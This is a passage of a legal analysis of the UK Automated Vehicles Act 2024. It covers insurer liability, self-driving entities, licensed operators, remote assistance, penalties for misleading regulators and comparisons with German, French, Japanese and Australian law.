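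Once the parties have settled the amount, section 5 lets the insurer claim against anyone else who is liable to the pedestrian for the accident. The insurer therefore takes on the difficult task of proving who else is liable. It might argue that the software firm was negligent in its testing, that the carmaker sold a defective product, or that another driver forced the taxi to swerve. It may also claim against the ASDE, but has to prove liability in the ordinary way. It cannot recover more from any party than that party would have owed the pedestrian.

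If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and presumably passes it on through premiums. For ordinary AI software, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's position was that the victim bears such a loss. The pedestrian is much better off than that victim, especially if nobody can establish why the software failed.

The protection depends on the vehicle being insured. If the taxi belonged to a public body exempt from compulsory insurance, the body would be liable as its owner. For other uninsured vehicles, the government is working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau on a way to compensate victims. The Bureau already compensates victims of uninsured drivers.

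### One entity for a long supply chain

The Law Commissions recommended making new legal entities responsible for the safety of self-driving vehicles, and the government adopted the idea to provide "clarity of responsibility". The rest of their scheme also depends on having an identifiable company. They wanted the regulator to be able to issue penalties, redress orders and compliance orders to that company, and the regulator relies on safety information that only the companies hold. The Commissions also wanted new offences to deter companies from misleading the regulator, because they found that existing offences, such as fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps.

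No single organisation is the obvious one to answer for the taxi. The carmaker may not understand the driving software in detail, and the software firm may know little about brakes. Other companies may supply the sensors and maps, and a highway authority might run some of the roadside electronics that count as the vehicle's equipment. In 2025 some respondents to the department suggested extending the safety principles to the supply chain and third-party providers. The department preferred to keep the principles focused on the vehicle, with the ASDE responsible for compliance.

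The Act allows any "person" who meets the requirements to be the ASDE, so the carmaker and the software firm can negotiate which of them takes the role. They might be tempted to put forward a small subsidiary with little to lose. The tests of financial standing and competence should make this difficult, because a company with no engineers and little money could hardly show that it would keep the taxi safe for years. Even a well-resourced ASDE will need contracts that oblige its suppliers to provide data and fixes quickly, since the regulator can act against it whether or not they cooperate.

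An authorised self-driving entity may go out of business before its vehicles wear out. The Secretary of State can then suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice. A private car with a self-driving feature for motorways would become an ordinary car, but a self-driving taxi would have to stay in its depot unless it had controls for a human driver.

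## The licensed no-user-in-charge operator

An ASDE answers for how the taxi drives, but a human taxi driver also notices flat tyres, helps passengers who fall ill and talks to police officers at cordons. The 2024 Act gives these non-driving tasks to the licensed operator. Under section 12(5), the operator should have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a no-user-in-charge journey.

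Every authorised vehicle must have an ASDE, but the UK Parliament left operator licensing to ministers' discretion. Under section 12(1), they "may" create a licensing scheme. Without a scheme there can be no licensed operators, and sending out a driverless taxi without a licensed operator is an offence under section 53. Ministers who want driverless services therefore have little choice in practice but to create a scheme, though self-driving cars with a user-in-charge could go ahead without one.

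Under section 12(3), an operator "oversees" a journey if the licensing regulations impose requirements on it for that journey, even if its staff are not monitoring the journey. So the taxi's owner does not commit the section 53 offence just because the operator's staff missed an alarm. The regulator would instead act against the operator for breaking the licensing requirements.

Those requirements do not exist yet. The questions in the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence are the fullest account of what they might contain.

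### What the job involves

The department suggested that an operator might monitor each vehicle's location, planned journey, occupants and load. It would need to detect mechanical faults, situations the driving software cannot handle, trouble with passengers or cargo, and emergencies that require talking to the public or the authorities. Depending on the business, it might also need support vehicles and staff who can speak to people through the vehicle.

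Crime on board is one of the harder problems. The department asked how operators should prevent and respond to drug-taking or sexual assault in a vehicle with no driver. A camera might let the control room see an assault, but nobody there could stop it from inside the vehicle. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers from assault or coercion, or for helping them in a medical emergency.

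Responsibility for maintenance and insurance will depend on who owns the vehicle. A fleet operator would probably handle both. If a private individual owns a driverless car, the operator might manage breakdowns while the owner remains responsible for insurance and roadworthiness. The owner would still need a licensed operator for every driverless trip, perhaps through a subscription. The department added that the insurance policy may need to cover remote human intervention as well as the vehicle's own driving.

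Besides taxis, the scheme will cover delivery vans, lorries, road sweepers and cars that park themselves. The law firm Weightmans' *Driverless trucks and vans* points out that many van fleets have never needed an operator's licence. Haulage companies, by contrast, already hold a goods vehicle operator's licence and may need a second licence in which "operator" means something different. The two regimes overlap on repute, finances, maintenance and overloading, and the department asked which of the existing rules it should drop or amend for driverless lorries. The Act lets ministers give licensing work to the traffic commissioners, which might reduce the duplication because the commissioners already license lorry operators.

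### Remote assistance and remote driving

When a vehicle's software can't handle a situation, an operator can help through remote assistance, in which staff only advise the software, or through remote driving, in which they take over some or all of the driving.

The department holds that remote assistance should not be safety-critical and that the software should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The taxi must therefore be able to wait safely for an answer, however long it takes. This protects passengers better than it protects everyone else, because a taxi waiting safely in the middle of a street may still block it.

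Remote driving could have three uses. A remote driver might move a broken-down vehicle to the roadside at low speed. They might take over briefly when advice is not enough, such as at unusual roadworks, and then hand back to the software. Or they might regularly drive the parts of a journey that the software is not designed for. In the department's example, a lorry drives itself on motorways and A-roads, and a remote driver covers the smaller roads between the motorway and each depot.

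The third use would involve far more remote driving than the other two, and the department has not said whether it will allow any of the three. It is worried about hacking, lost connections, delays in the video or controls, and remote drivers who cannot sense the vehicle's surroundings as well as someone in the cab. Another difficulty is that the approval process for a car's steering wheel and pedals may not cover control-room equipment.

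Nobody has set a limit on how many vehicles one assistant may support. Suppose each taxi in a fleet of 100 asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes three minutes. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy ten assistants. If a power cut puts the traffic lights out and 40 taxis ask for help at once, 30 have to wait. A fixed ratio of one assistant to ten taxis would look adequate on average but not during a surge like this, so a limit on waiting times might work better. The department asked which factors should determine the number of vehicles per assistant, and about assistants' training, health, vetting and working hours.

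### Getting a licence and contracting out

A licensed operator must meet the same three general standards as an ASDE. To judge repute, the department suggested checking whether an applicant has misled regulators anywhere in the world or failed to comply with their directions. That would matter for foreign robotaxi companies with a record in other countries. To judge finances, it suggested checking for insolvency, debts and court judgments, and whether the applicant has enough money to meet regulators' demands. It wants the tests to be proportionate so they do not keep new companies out.

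The department expects some operators to contract out maintenance, data management or even the remote control room. The operator would keep "ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility" for overseeing the journey. If a contractor ignored an alert, the regulator could still pursue the operator, which would then have to recover its losses under the contract. The department asked what restrictions to place on contracting out. There is a good case for some, because an operator that contracts out everything may have no staff who can tell whether the contractor is doing the work properly.

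### When the ASDE escapes a sanction

When an authorised vehicle commits a traffic infraction, sections 34 to 36 let the Secretary of State issue three kinds of notice to its ASDE. A compliance notice requires it to make similar infractions less likely, a redress notice requires it to put right the effects on other road users, and a monetary penalty notice fines it. The ASDE is exempt from all three if it appears to the Secretary of State that a licensed operator's breach of the licensing regulations "wholly caused" the infraction.

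This exemption is narrow. The ASDE loses it if the software contributed at all. It covers only breaches by an operator, so it does not apply when a hacker or a freak storm was to blame. A careless decision by the operator would not exempt the ASDE either, unless it broke a requirement in the regulations. The way ministers write the operator's rules will therefore affect whether the ASDE is exempt. For instance, a breach would be much easier to prove if the rules required operators to answer alerts within a minute than if they imposed a general duty to respond promptly.

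The operator never receives a notice for the infraction itself. The regulator has to show that the operator broke a licensing requirement or ignored an earlier notice.

Weightmans gives the example of a driverless van with mud on a sensor. If the van ran a red light, the operator might have breached a duty to clean the sensor before the journey. But the ASDE could hardly claim that the operator wholly caused the infraction, because safe driving software should detect the blocked sensor and stop the van. Similar reasoning applies to most infractions by a moving vehicle. The exemption fits better where the software did nothing wrong, as when a taxi enters London's congestion charge zone and an operator whose licence requires it to pay the charge forgets to do so.

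Even then, the exemption covers only notices. The section 8 powers over the authorisation itself contain no exception for an operator's failures.

### A stalled taxi and an ambulance

Suppose the Birmingham taxi stops in a narrow one-way street and an ambulance behind it cannot pass. A software firm is the ASDE, and a separate fleet company is the licensed operator. A human driver who leaves a car where it causes an unnecessary obstruction commits an offence, so the taxi probably commits a traffic infraction if it stays longer than necessary.

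A self-driving taxi can commit an infraction only while its self-driving feature is on. If a fault made the feature switch off, the taxi could keep blocking the street without committing an infraction. The regulator can prevent this when it specifies in the authorisation how the feature switches off.

**A driving-software fault.** The software mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a person and stops the taxi. The control room answers within seconds, sees that the road is clear and advises the taxi to pull into a loading bay, but the software rejects the advice. The operator warns the ambulance service and sends a crew, who clear the street in 20 minutes. The operator has probably met its licensing requirements. If so, the regulator has no ground for a notice against it. The ASDE could face all three kinds of notice. The Secretary of State could also suspend the authorisation if other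 taxis might make the same mistake.

A taxi stops for a sheet of plastic in its lane and sends its operator a request for advice, as the regulator knew it would when it granted the authorisation. An assistant could see at a glance that the taxi can drive over the plastic, but nobody reads the alert for 15 minutes, and the taxi is still stopped when an ambulance arrives after five minutes. If the regulations require a prompt answer, the operator has broken them and can face notices of its own.

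The ASDE will say that the operator wholly caused the obstruction. The operator may reply that better software would have recognised the plastic, or at least stopped closer to the kerb. The ASDE has the stronger argument, because the regulator accepted a taxi that sometimes needs help, and none came. If the Secretary of State agrees, the ASDE avoids the notices, although its authorisation is still technically at risk.

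In this case, both companies fail. The software stops for the reflection, and nobody reads the alert for 15 minutes. This time the taxi would have accepted advice, so the ambulance would have got through if either company had done its job. The operator did not wholly cause the infraction, so the regulator can issue notices to the ASDE for the infraction and to the operator for its breach.

The Act has no formula for dividing the blame between them. The Secretary of State can choose whether to issue notices, and could fine the operator heavily and the ASDE lightly or not at all. But an ASDE whose software was only a small part of the problem has no right to the exemption, so it has a reason to choose its operators carefully and make them promise compensation in their contracts. Both companies will also want good records, because the operator may need the ASDE's data to prove how the taxi responded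 to the operator's advice, and the ASDE may need the operator's data to prove when someone read the alert.

### One company in both roles

The department expects some organisations to be both ASDE and licensed operator, and has committed to designing an integrated scheme for them. The exemption gives such a company little protection. Read literally, sections 34 to 36 would still protect it as ASDE if its own control room wholly caused an infraction, but the regulator could penalise it as operator for the same failure. The cause would mainly affect the remedy, since a compliance notice might require more staff if the control room was at fault and new software if the driving system was.

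Combining the roles has advantages for the public. The regulator does not have to settle disputes between two companies that might withhold data from each other. A single company can also decide sensibly whether to fix a recurring problem with better software or more assistants, whereas two companies might each wait for the other to pay.

The main disadvantage of combining the roles is the loss of an outside check on the software. A separate operator that keeps rescuing stalled taxis has a commercial reason to complain about the software, and it might tell the regulator. A combined company could quietly hire more assistants and leave the fault unfixed. A combined company would also be harder to replace. If a separate operator loses its licence, another may be able to take over its taxis, but if a combined company fails, the fleet also needs a new ASDE.

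A group of companies might instead deliberately split the roles by putting the control room in a small subsidiary that can take the blame, although the word "wholly" makes this less attractive.

### Passenger permits and the London launch

Nobody can yet be a licensed operator, but since May companies have been able to apply for the passenger-service permits in Part 5 of the Act. A permit lets them carry paying passengers outside the ordinary taxi, private-hire and bus legislation. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) set a maximum term of five years, the same as for a private-hire operator's licence. Of the 136 respondents to the question, 52% agreed with this maximum. Those who disagreed mostly wanted permits of up to a year because the technology is changing fast. The department plans to issue permits of only about 12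 to 18 months for the first pilots. The department also widened the information that emergency responders can receive, so that they know how to deal with a driverless vehicle.

A pilot without a safety driver needs more than this permit. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) explains that the vehicle must also be on the list kept under the 2018 Act and have a special order exempting it from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a motor vehicle unattended. To get the exemption, the company running the pilot has to show that it can:

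- detect and respond to problems with the vehicle, its passengers and its load;
- limit remote assistance to advice, with a fallback if communications fail;
- maintain the vehicle, manage its software and check it before it sets out;
- insure against all liabilities from the vehicle and its operation;
- follow an incident plan that takes account of what the emergency services need.

Assessors will read the company's procedures and then visit to watch staff carry them out. The company must report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours of learning about them. The company's work is close to what a licensed operator would do under the Act, so the pilots should give ministers some evidence before they settle the licensing rules.

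In London, central government grants the permit, but Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, must consent to any service that resembles a taxi. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date. The committee had heard of awkward encounters between driverless vehicles and emergency services and wanted the guidance to require clear plans for dealing with such encounters. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), the committee also wanted TfL to issue and withdraw the permits itself and to limit the size of fleets.

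London's first commercial service did not use the new permits. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve began offering rides in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that TfL had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial. Uber may match a customer with one of these cars at no extra cost, and the customer can switch to a conventional ride before it arrives.

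TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explained that this older regime requires a licensed driver to sit behind the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey. Popa called the reason for the driver legal, not technical. That explanation is incomplete, because the companies chose this route when the permit scheme already allowed trials with or without a safety driver. They may have wanted to start sooner, or may not have been ready to remove the driver.

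The service therefore gives little evidence about how a licensed operator would cope. If one of the cars stalls in front of an ambulance, its driver can take the wheel and move it. According to Popa, no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London as of 4 September. EconoTimes reported on 1 November that the cars still had licensed drivers, and no service without drivers appears to have started in London by early December.

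## Duties to tell the truth, penalties and investigations

The regulator depends on safety information that only the companies hold, such as the software firm's test results and the fleet company's control-room recordings. The 2024 Act therefore makes it a crime to mislead the regulator about safety, whereas an ASDE faces only civil and regulatory sanctions for a traffic infraction.

### What companies have to hand over

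Section 14 lets ministers require ASDEs and licensed operators to collect data and share it with public authorities or with private businesses such as insurers, as long as the regulations state the purpose. The Department for Transport expects companies to include traffic infractions in their regular reports, though it also asked how a company would know about them. For example, a taxi that misreads a 20 mph sign as 30 mph will not record that it was speeding. The regulator will therefore need other sources, and ministers can require the police and highway authorities to report incidents to it.

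If the routine data isn't enough, the Secretary of State can send the company an information notice, which specifies what to provide and by when. An interview notice requires the company to take every reasonable step to get someone to a meeting, which can be a video call, to answer questions. The notice can name a person or describe a group, such as the engineers who tested the taxi at junctions. It can cover former staff and contractors, including people with no other connection to the UK.

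Section 22 gives these people a reason to answer frankly. If an engineer admits in an interview to approving an unsafe update, prosecutors cannot use that statement against the engineer. The main exceptions are cases about false or withheld information.

Ignoring either kind of notice, or lying in response to it, is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. The Secretary of State can also ask the High Court to order compliance or a magistrate to issue a search warrant. Searchers may use reasonable force, but may take an item away only if copying it would not be enough. They cannot demand material covered by legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. A company might therefore route its internal safety reviews through its lawyers, although test results do not become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

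### False and missing safety information

The UK Parliament created three offences in section 24, each with a maximum sentence of five years:

- A company gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety.
- A company fails to provide safety information that the regulations or an information notice require.
- Anyone destroys, alters or suppresses required safety information, intending to keep an accurate version from the Secretary of State.

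A company can commit any of these offences while it is still applying for a role, so its duty to tell the truth starts before it is first authorised.

The prosecutor has to prove intent only for destroying, altering or suppressing information. A company that supplies false information commits an offence even if it believed the information was true, unless it proves that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. An ASDE would struggle to prove due diligence if software wrote its safety reports and nobody at the company read them. By contrast, when a company's AI system gives investors false information, the prosecutor has to show what the company knew.

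Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Companies objected to a similar test at the consultation stage. The Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses written jointly with its English counterpart, includes Oxbotica's complaint that everything about operating a vehicle on a public road could count as relevant. Crashes usually result from several unlikely events at once, and no company can report every combination. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders and the law firm Mills & Reeve added in a joint response that drug companies face comparable offences but have extensive guidance on what to disclose.

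The Act partly addresses this complaint, because a company commits the withholding offence only if a regulation or notice required the information. Ministers can make the duty clear by writing a precise list of required information. But a company could then stay silent about an unexpected danger that is not on the list.

Two other law firms, Burges Salmon and BLM, asked about statements that are true when a company makes them but later become untrue. Section 24 contains no general duty to correct them. The regulations ought to impose one, because a software update could introduce a fault long after the regulator has read the safety case (the company's documented argument that the vehicle is safe).

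### Who can go to prison

A court can impose an unlimited fine on a company but cannot imprison it, so the Act also makes some individuals liable. Regulations may require each regulated body to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information the body gives the government. If the company commits an offence under section 20 (on notices) or section 24, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they prove they personally took all reasonable precautions.

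The company's defence does not protect this person. In principle, a court could acquit a company whose checks were sound and convict the individual for neglecting their part in them. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA thought this personal risk was excessive because nobody could understand an entire safety case. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart still wanted a named person to sign it, and expected signatories to document the steps they took so that they could rely on the defence.

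A senior manager commits the offence only by consenting to or conniving in it, which roughly means knowing about it and letting it happen. The Commissions had consulted on including neglect. The UK Parliament left neglect out of these offences but included it in the offences of marketing an ordinary car as self-driving, so a careless director can be guilty over a misleading advertisement but not a misleading safety case.

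The engineers who know most may fall outside both categories. Wayve told the Commissions that some of the most senior people in a technology company are technical leads who manage nobody. Unless the company nominates them, these engineers are liable under the Act mainly for tampering with information or for lying in response to a notice. An engineer who knowingly drafted a false report might also be liable under the general law on helping others to commit crimes.

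### Compliance, redress and monetary penalties

Most breaches will probably never reach a criminal court. The Department for Transport wants the regulator to start with advice, warnings and discussion where appropriate, and to issue formal notices if these fail or would clearly not be enough.

A compliance notice can set a deadline for correcting software. A redress notice can cover mere annoyance to road users. If it orders the company to pay someone, that person can recover the money as a civil debt. A monetary penalty can grow each day if the company keeps breaking the regulations or ignoring an earlier notice. Before issuing any of these notices, the Secretary of State must explain the reasons and consider the company's response. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

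Ministers have yet to set the maximum fine, and both Houses must approve it. The department is considering three models from other laws. The Gas Act 1986 allows up to 10% of turnover, and the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 sets a fixed limit of £2 million for some breaches. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act lets ministers count the turnover of connected companies. If an ASDE with a turnover of £20 million belongs to a group with a turnover of £50 billion, a 4% limit would be £800,000 based on the ASDE's turnover alone and £2 billion based on the group's. Counting the whole group would remove most of the advantage of putting a small subsidiary forward as the ASDE.

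### A junction left out of an application

Suppose the software firm applies to be the ASDE for the Birmingham taxi. In testing, its software sometimes treated a double mini-roundabout as a single one and failed to give way at the second. An engineer wrote a report about this, but the firm omits it from the application and states that the software handled all common junctions reliably. The government then authorises the taxi for an area with several of these roundabouts.

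Unless it has a defence, the firm has already committed an offence under section 24, even though the taxi has not hurt anyone. The case would be harder if the application had not mentioned junctions, because the prosecutor would have to show that the omission made the application misleading or that the regulations required the firm to disclose such results.

Whether the firm has a defence depends on why it left the report out. If a good tracking system lost the report through a fault that careful checks would have missed, the firm might prove due diligence. If a senior manager read it and decided that disclosure would delay the launch, the firm has no realistic defence and the manager is guilty as well. A nominated individual who never saw the report would need to prove that they had asked about test failures and checked the answers.

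Six months later, a cyclist films the taxi failing to give way, and the regulator sends the firm an information notice for all the junction tests. If the firm hands over the report, it can expect a compliance notice and possibly suspension of its authorisation. It could also be fined or prosecuted for having left the report out, but section 36(11) prevents it from being both fined and convicted for the same conduct. Anyone at the firm who deletes the report instead commits a further offence.

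If the taxi kills a cyclist at one of the roundabouts, the offence can be aggravated under section 25, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Section 25 applies where the false or missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone while the self-driving feature is on. The prosecutor does not have to show that the government would have refused the authorisation if it had read the report.

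If the taxi had killed someone at a zebra crossing, the firm would probably face only the section 24 offence, because the report concerned a different danger. Courts will have to decide how broadly to define a "kind" of incident. The firm also has a defence if it can prove that its earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because it had corrected the software months before the crash.

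SMMT and Mills & Reeve had opposed a similar test, arguing that causation was too uncertain to justify such heavy penalties. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, was also uneasy about punishing people for bad luck. But it saw a good argument for making the company prove that its misrepresentation had done no harm, because the link between a misrepresentation and a death is hard to trace. The Act follows this reasoning in part. The prosecutor must still prove a death or serious injury, but the company has to prove that its offence was no longer relevant.

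It is less clear who could serve the 14 years in prison. The Department for Transport has described the aggravated offence of giving misleading information or withholding it as one that a regulated body commits. But section 25 applies to any "person" who committed the underlying offence, which includes the nominated individual and the complicit manager. The second reading seems better, because a company cannot be imprisoned.

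Under the rule against double punishment, if the regulator had fined the firm for hiding the report before the crash, a court could not convict the firm of the aggravated offence for the same omission unless the fine was no longer in force. The individuals could still be prosecuted, because the rule protects only the regulated body. Even so, the regulator should be wary of settling a serious case with a quick fine.

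The firm could still face notices, warrants and fines over its time as an ASDE after giving up the role, because the Act treats a former regulated body as if it still held the role for these purposes. Section 24 appears to leave a gap, because it covers misleading statements only by companies that hold a role or are seeking one. A former ASDE that lied about its old tests would probably have to be prosecuted under section 20, where the maximum sentence is two years. A fine is also of little use against a company that has dissolved.

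### Inspectors who do not assign blame

After the cyclist's death, the regulator would investigate whether to punish the firm. Separate inspectors could investigate the same crash, but only to find out what caused it and how to prevent another. The Department for Transport is modelling them on Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators. The inspectors can look into near misses as well as crashes, and make non-binding recommendations to companies, the police or the government.

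The inspectors can require anyone to hand over evidence, and can interview a witness before the police do. Obstructing them carries up to two years in prison. But under section 61, establishing blame or liability is no part of their purpose. Their reports may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, but cannot give an opinion on it.

The separation makes sense because the people who best understand a crash may also have the most to fear from prosecution. The investigations also differ in scope. A regulator might stop once it established that the firm hid a test result, while an inspector could go on to ask why the software misread the road markings and whether other companies' vehicles would make the same mistake.

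The department plans a data-sharing firewall so that the regulator cannot obtain the inspectors' evidence and has to collect its own. The inspectors may use material the regulator has already gathered, so that companies are spared duplicate requests. The Act leaves ministers to decide whether courts can use the inspectors' reports and evidence. Until ministers decide, an engineer has no assurance that a frank account given to the inspectors will stay out of a trial.

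### Whether the duties will work

SMMT and Mills & Reeve warned that criminal liability could encourage companies to push decisions down to junior staff, or to divide the work so that senior managers know less. They wanted to reserve it for extreme behaviour. The Act reduces this risk by punishing the concealment of a fault rather than the fault itself, so a firm that reports a fault commits no offence under section 24. Testing less doesn't protect a firm either, because ignorance is a defence only if the firm exercised due diligence. But disclosing a fault may still delay an authorisation or lead to a suspension. Companies will be more open if the regulator treats those that report promptly better than those it catches hiding faults.

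The due diligence defence might also be too generous. A large company can produce audits, training records and signatures for almost any decision, and a jury may struggle to tell careful checking from paperwork. The wording is demanding, however, because the company has to prove that it took *all* reasonable precautions. The self-driving technology company Mobileye asked for a definition of those precautions. A fixed checklist would give companies certainty, but it would also make the test easier to satisfy on paper.

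The most serious weakness is that the regulator may not know what to ask for. An information notice must specify the information required, and an official who has never heard of a problem with double mini-roundabouts is unlikely to request the relevant tests. The department has asked what specialist knowledge investigators will need, and whether encryption and proprietary software will keep them from the data. Interviews with engineers and the power to make a company supply its data in a different form will help, but a standing duty to report known failures would help more, because it would not depend on the regulator asking the right question.

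The government still needs engineers to read the answers and notice what is missing. Section 43 lets ministers base companies' fees on the cost of regulating them, so the government could charge the industry for these engineers.

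## Who answers for driverless vehicles in Germany, France, Japan and Australia

Germany, France and Japan all had laws on driverless vehicles in force before the UK Parliament passed the 2024 Act, and Australia has been working on one since 2016. Each country has had to decide whom to name before a vehicle drives itself, who monitors it, who compensates an injured person and whom the state can punish. They largely agree on compensation but differ more on whether a company, the vehicle's keeper or an individual human should carry the main responsibility.

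### Germany: manufacturer, keeper and supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. According to the government's bill, published by the federal parliament (Bundestag), trials were already possible, but regular operation needed national legislation because there were no harmonised international rules. Before a vehicle can operate, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must issue it an operating permit, and an authority in the relevant federal state must approve the area.

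The Act divides the continuing duties among three parties. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, and must be able to show throughout the vehicle's working life that its electronics are protected against attack. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, usually the registered owner. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, check it each day before it sets out and arrange for someone to supervise it.

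In Germany, the technical supervisor must be a human being. The supervisor can switch off the self-driving function and can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it is stuck, but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. According to the German government's summary, *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, only the vehicle itself does the steering. It must check even a manoeuvre that the supervisor has chosen, and if the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must stop somewhere safe instead.

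*German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a presentation by the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, described this supervision as consistent with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Having a human supervisor made it easier to reconcile an empty vehicle with that requirement. The original framework excluded remote driving, but a separate ordinance has allowed it since 2025.

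In Germany, an injured person can claim from the vehicle's keeper, or directly from the keeper's insurer, without showing that anyone was careless. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, explains that the keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure, and that a technical defect or software error does not normally count. Parliament doubled the maximum compensation for death and injury to €10 million for cases where an automated system causes the harm.

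German law presumes that a human driver who causes an accident was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. It makes no such presumption against a technical supervisor, so a claimant must prove that the supervisor carelessly broke a duty. The keeper must also buy liability insurance for the supervisor, as the Library of Congress (2021) noted. This insurance protects the supervisor from financial ruin but not from prosecution. German criminal law punishes only individuals, although authorities can fine a company for offences that its managers commit.

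Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, argued that a private person who wanted a driverless car for their own use could hardly meet the keeper's duties. Unlike a bus company, a family has no workshop or control room. Even businesses object to some of the duties. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, called a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults. A fixed interval seems crude for vehicles that may cover very different distances, but self-diagnosis will not reveal a fault in the diagnostic system itself.

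Few of these rules have been tested in practice. On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit, the kind a driverless vehicle needs. Driverless technology was used only in trials, under separate permissions. The reason given in studies and by companies was mainly the lack of international standards, since manufacturers want to sell the same vehicle outside Germany. European Union approval did not yet help much, because it limited each small series to 1,500 vehicles a year. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen aimed to put robotaxis into service during 2026. In August, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo would begin in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

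### France: a manufacturer that can be prosecuted

France changed its Highway Code by an ordinance of April 2021, which has applied since September 2022. Article L123-1 frees the driver from criminal responsibility for what the car does while an automated system controls it within its conditions of use. Like Britain's user-in-charge, the driver must be ready to respond to a request to take over, and becomes responsible again once the time allowed for taking over runs out. Unlike a user-in-charge, the driver must still obey police officers and give way to emergency vehicles while the system is driving.

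Article L123-2 makes the manufacturer, or its authorised representative in the European Union, criminally responsible for unintentional killing or injury during the same period. Prosecutors still have to prove fault, which in French law includes carelessness and the breach of a safety duty, so the manufacturer is not guilty if no reasonable manufacturer could have prevented the crash.

Article L123-2 seems to cover only killing and injury, so if a car runs a red light and hits nobody, the driver has immunity and prosecutors cannot charge the manufacturer under the article. In Britain, running the light would be a traffic infraction. The phrase "conditions of use" may also cause disputes, because a manufacturer can reduce its own criminal exposure by writing narrow conditions. A prosecutor would then have to ask why the system kept driving outside them.

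In France, a vehicle with nobody aboard to take over can carry passengers only as part of an "automated road transport system", on routes or in zones fixed in advance. The organiser of the service decides when to open it, after an approved independent body has assessed the evidence of its safety. A trained and authorised person must be able to intervene from outside the vehicle, for instance by telling it to break off a manoeuvre or take another route. France therefore names the organiser in advance but singles out a different party for prosecution afterwards.

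In France, compensation follows a 1985 law that predates the rules on driverless vehicles. The insurer of a vehicle involved in an accident must pay an injured pedestrian or cyclist, and cannot refuse because of force majeure or someone else's act. Ordinary carelessness by the victim does not reduce the payment for injuries. The claim fails only if the victim's inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident, and children under 16 and people over 70 have stronger protection.

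French prosecutors do not appear to have charged a manufacturer under L123-2. Driverless services remain small. In 2025 the Chinese company WeRide announced that it had permission to test a shuttle without a driver at a business park near Valence, in the south-east.

### Japan: a permit with a named supervisor

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022 and began issuing permits on 1 April 2023 for "specified automated operation", which means running a vehicle with no driver on a system that can stop safely by itself. Whoever wants to run the vehicle applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, and submits a plan of the route, equipment and staff. For a passenger service, the commission must consult the mayors of the places on the route. It must also be satisfied that the service will not seriously obstruct other traffic and will benefit local people.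 None of the other countries makes local benefit so formal a part of its national test.

The permit holder has to appoint a specified automated operation supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it from a control room. The supervisor does not count as a driver, but must end the automated operation immediately if they find that the system is not working properly. After a crash, a remote supervisor has to call the emergency services, report to the police and make sure the holder's staff go to the scene. Failing to carry out these duties after a crash can be a crime.

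The commission can suspend or revoke the permit, and the police can suspend it provisionally after a crash. Japan makes both a business and a person answerable, and ties the person's duties to events they can see on a screen.

In Japan, a 1955 law governs compensation for death and injury caused by vehicles. Whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit must pay unless they prove three things: that they and the driver took care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. The last requirement makes the defence very hard to use when software has failed. The law does not cover property damage, so owners must claim under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

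Japan's first permitted driverless service opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. Small electric carts carry visitors for about two kilometres along a former railway line, at roughly 12 kilometres an hour. That October, a cart grazed a bicycle parked beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until the following March while its operators corrected the recognition software, which had failed to detect a bicycle with no rider. A five-month closure after such a minor collision suggests considerable caution. Closing for that long would be much harder for a city that depended on its robotaxis than for a small tourist service.

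### Australia: a company with a lasting duty, but no law yet

Australia's plan is the closest to Britain's. The federal infrastructure and transport department is drafting an Automated Vehicle Safety Law that would make a certified corporation, the automated driving system entity (ADSE), rather than the human driver, responsible for the safety of the driving system. The corporation would have to show that it has the skills and capacity for the job. It would appear on a public register, and a new national regulator would oversee it.

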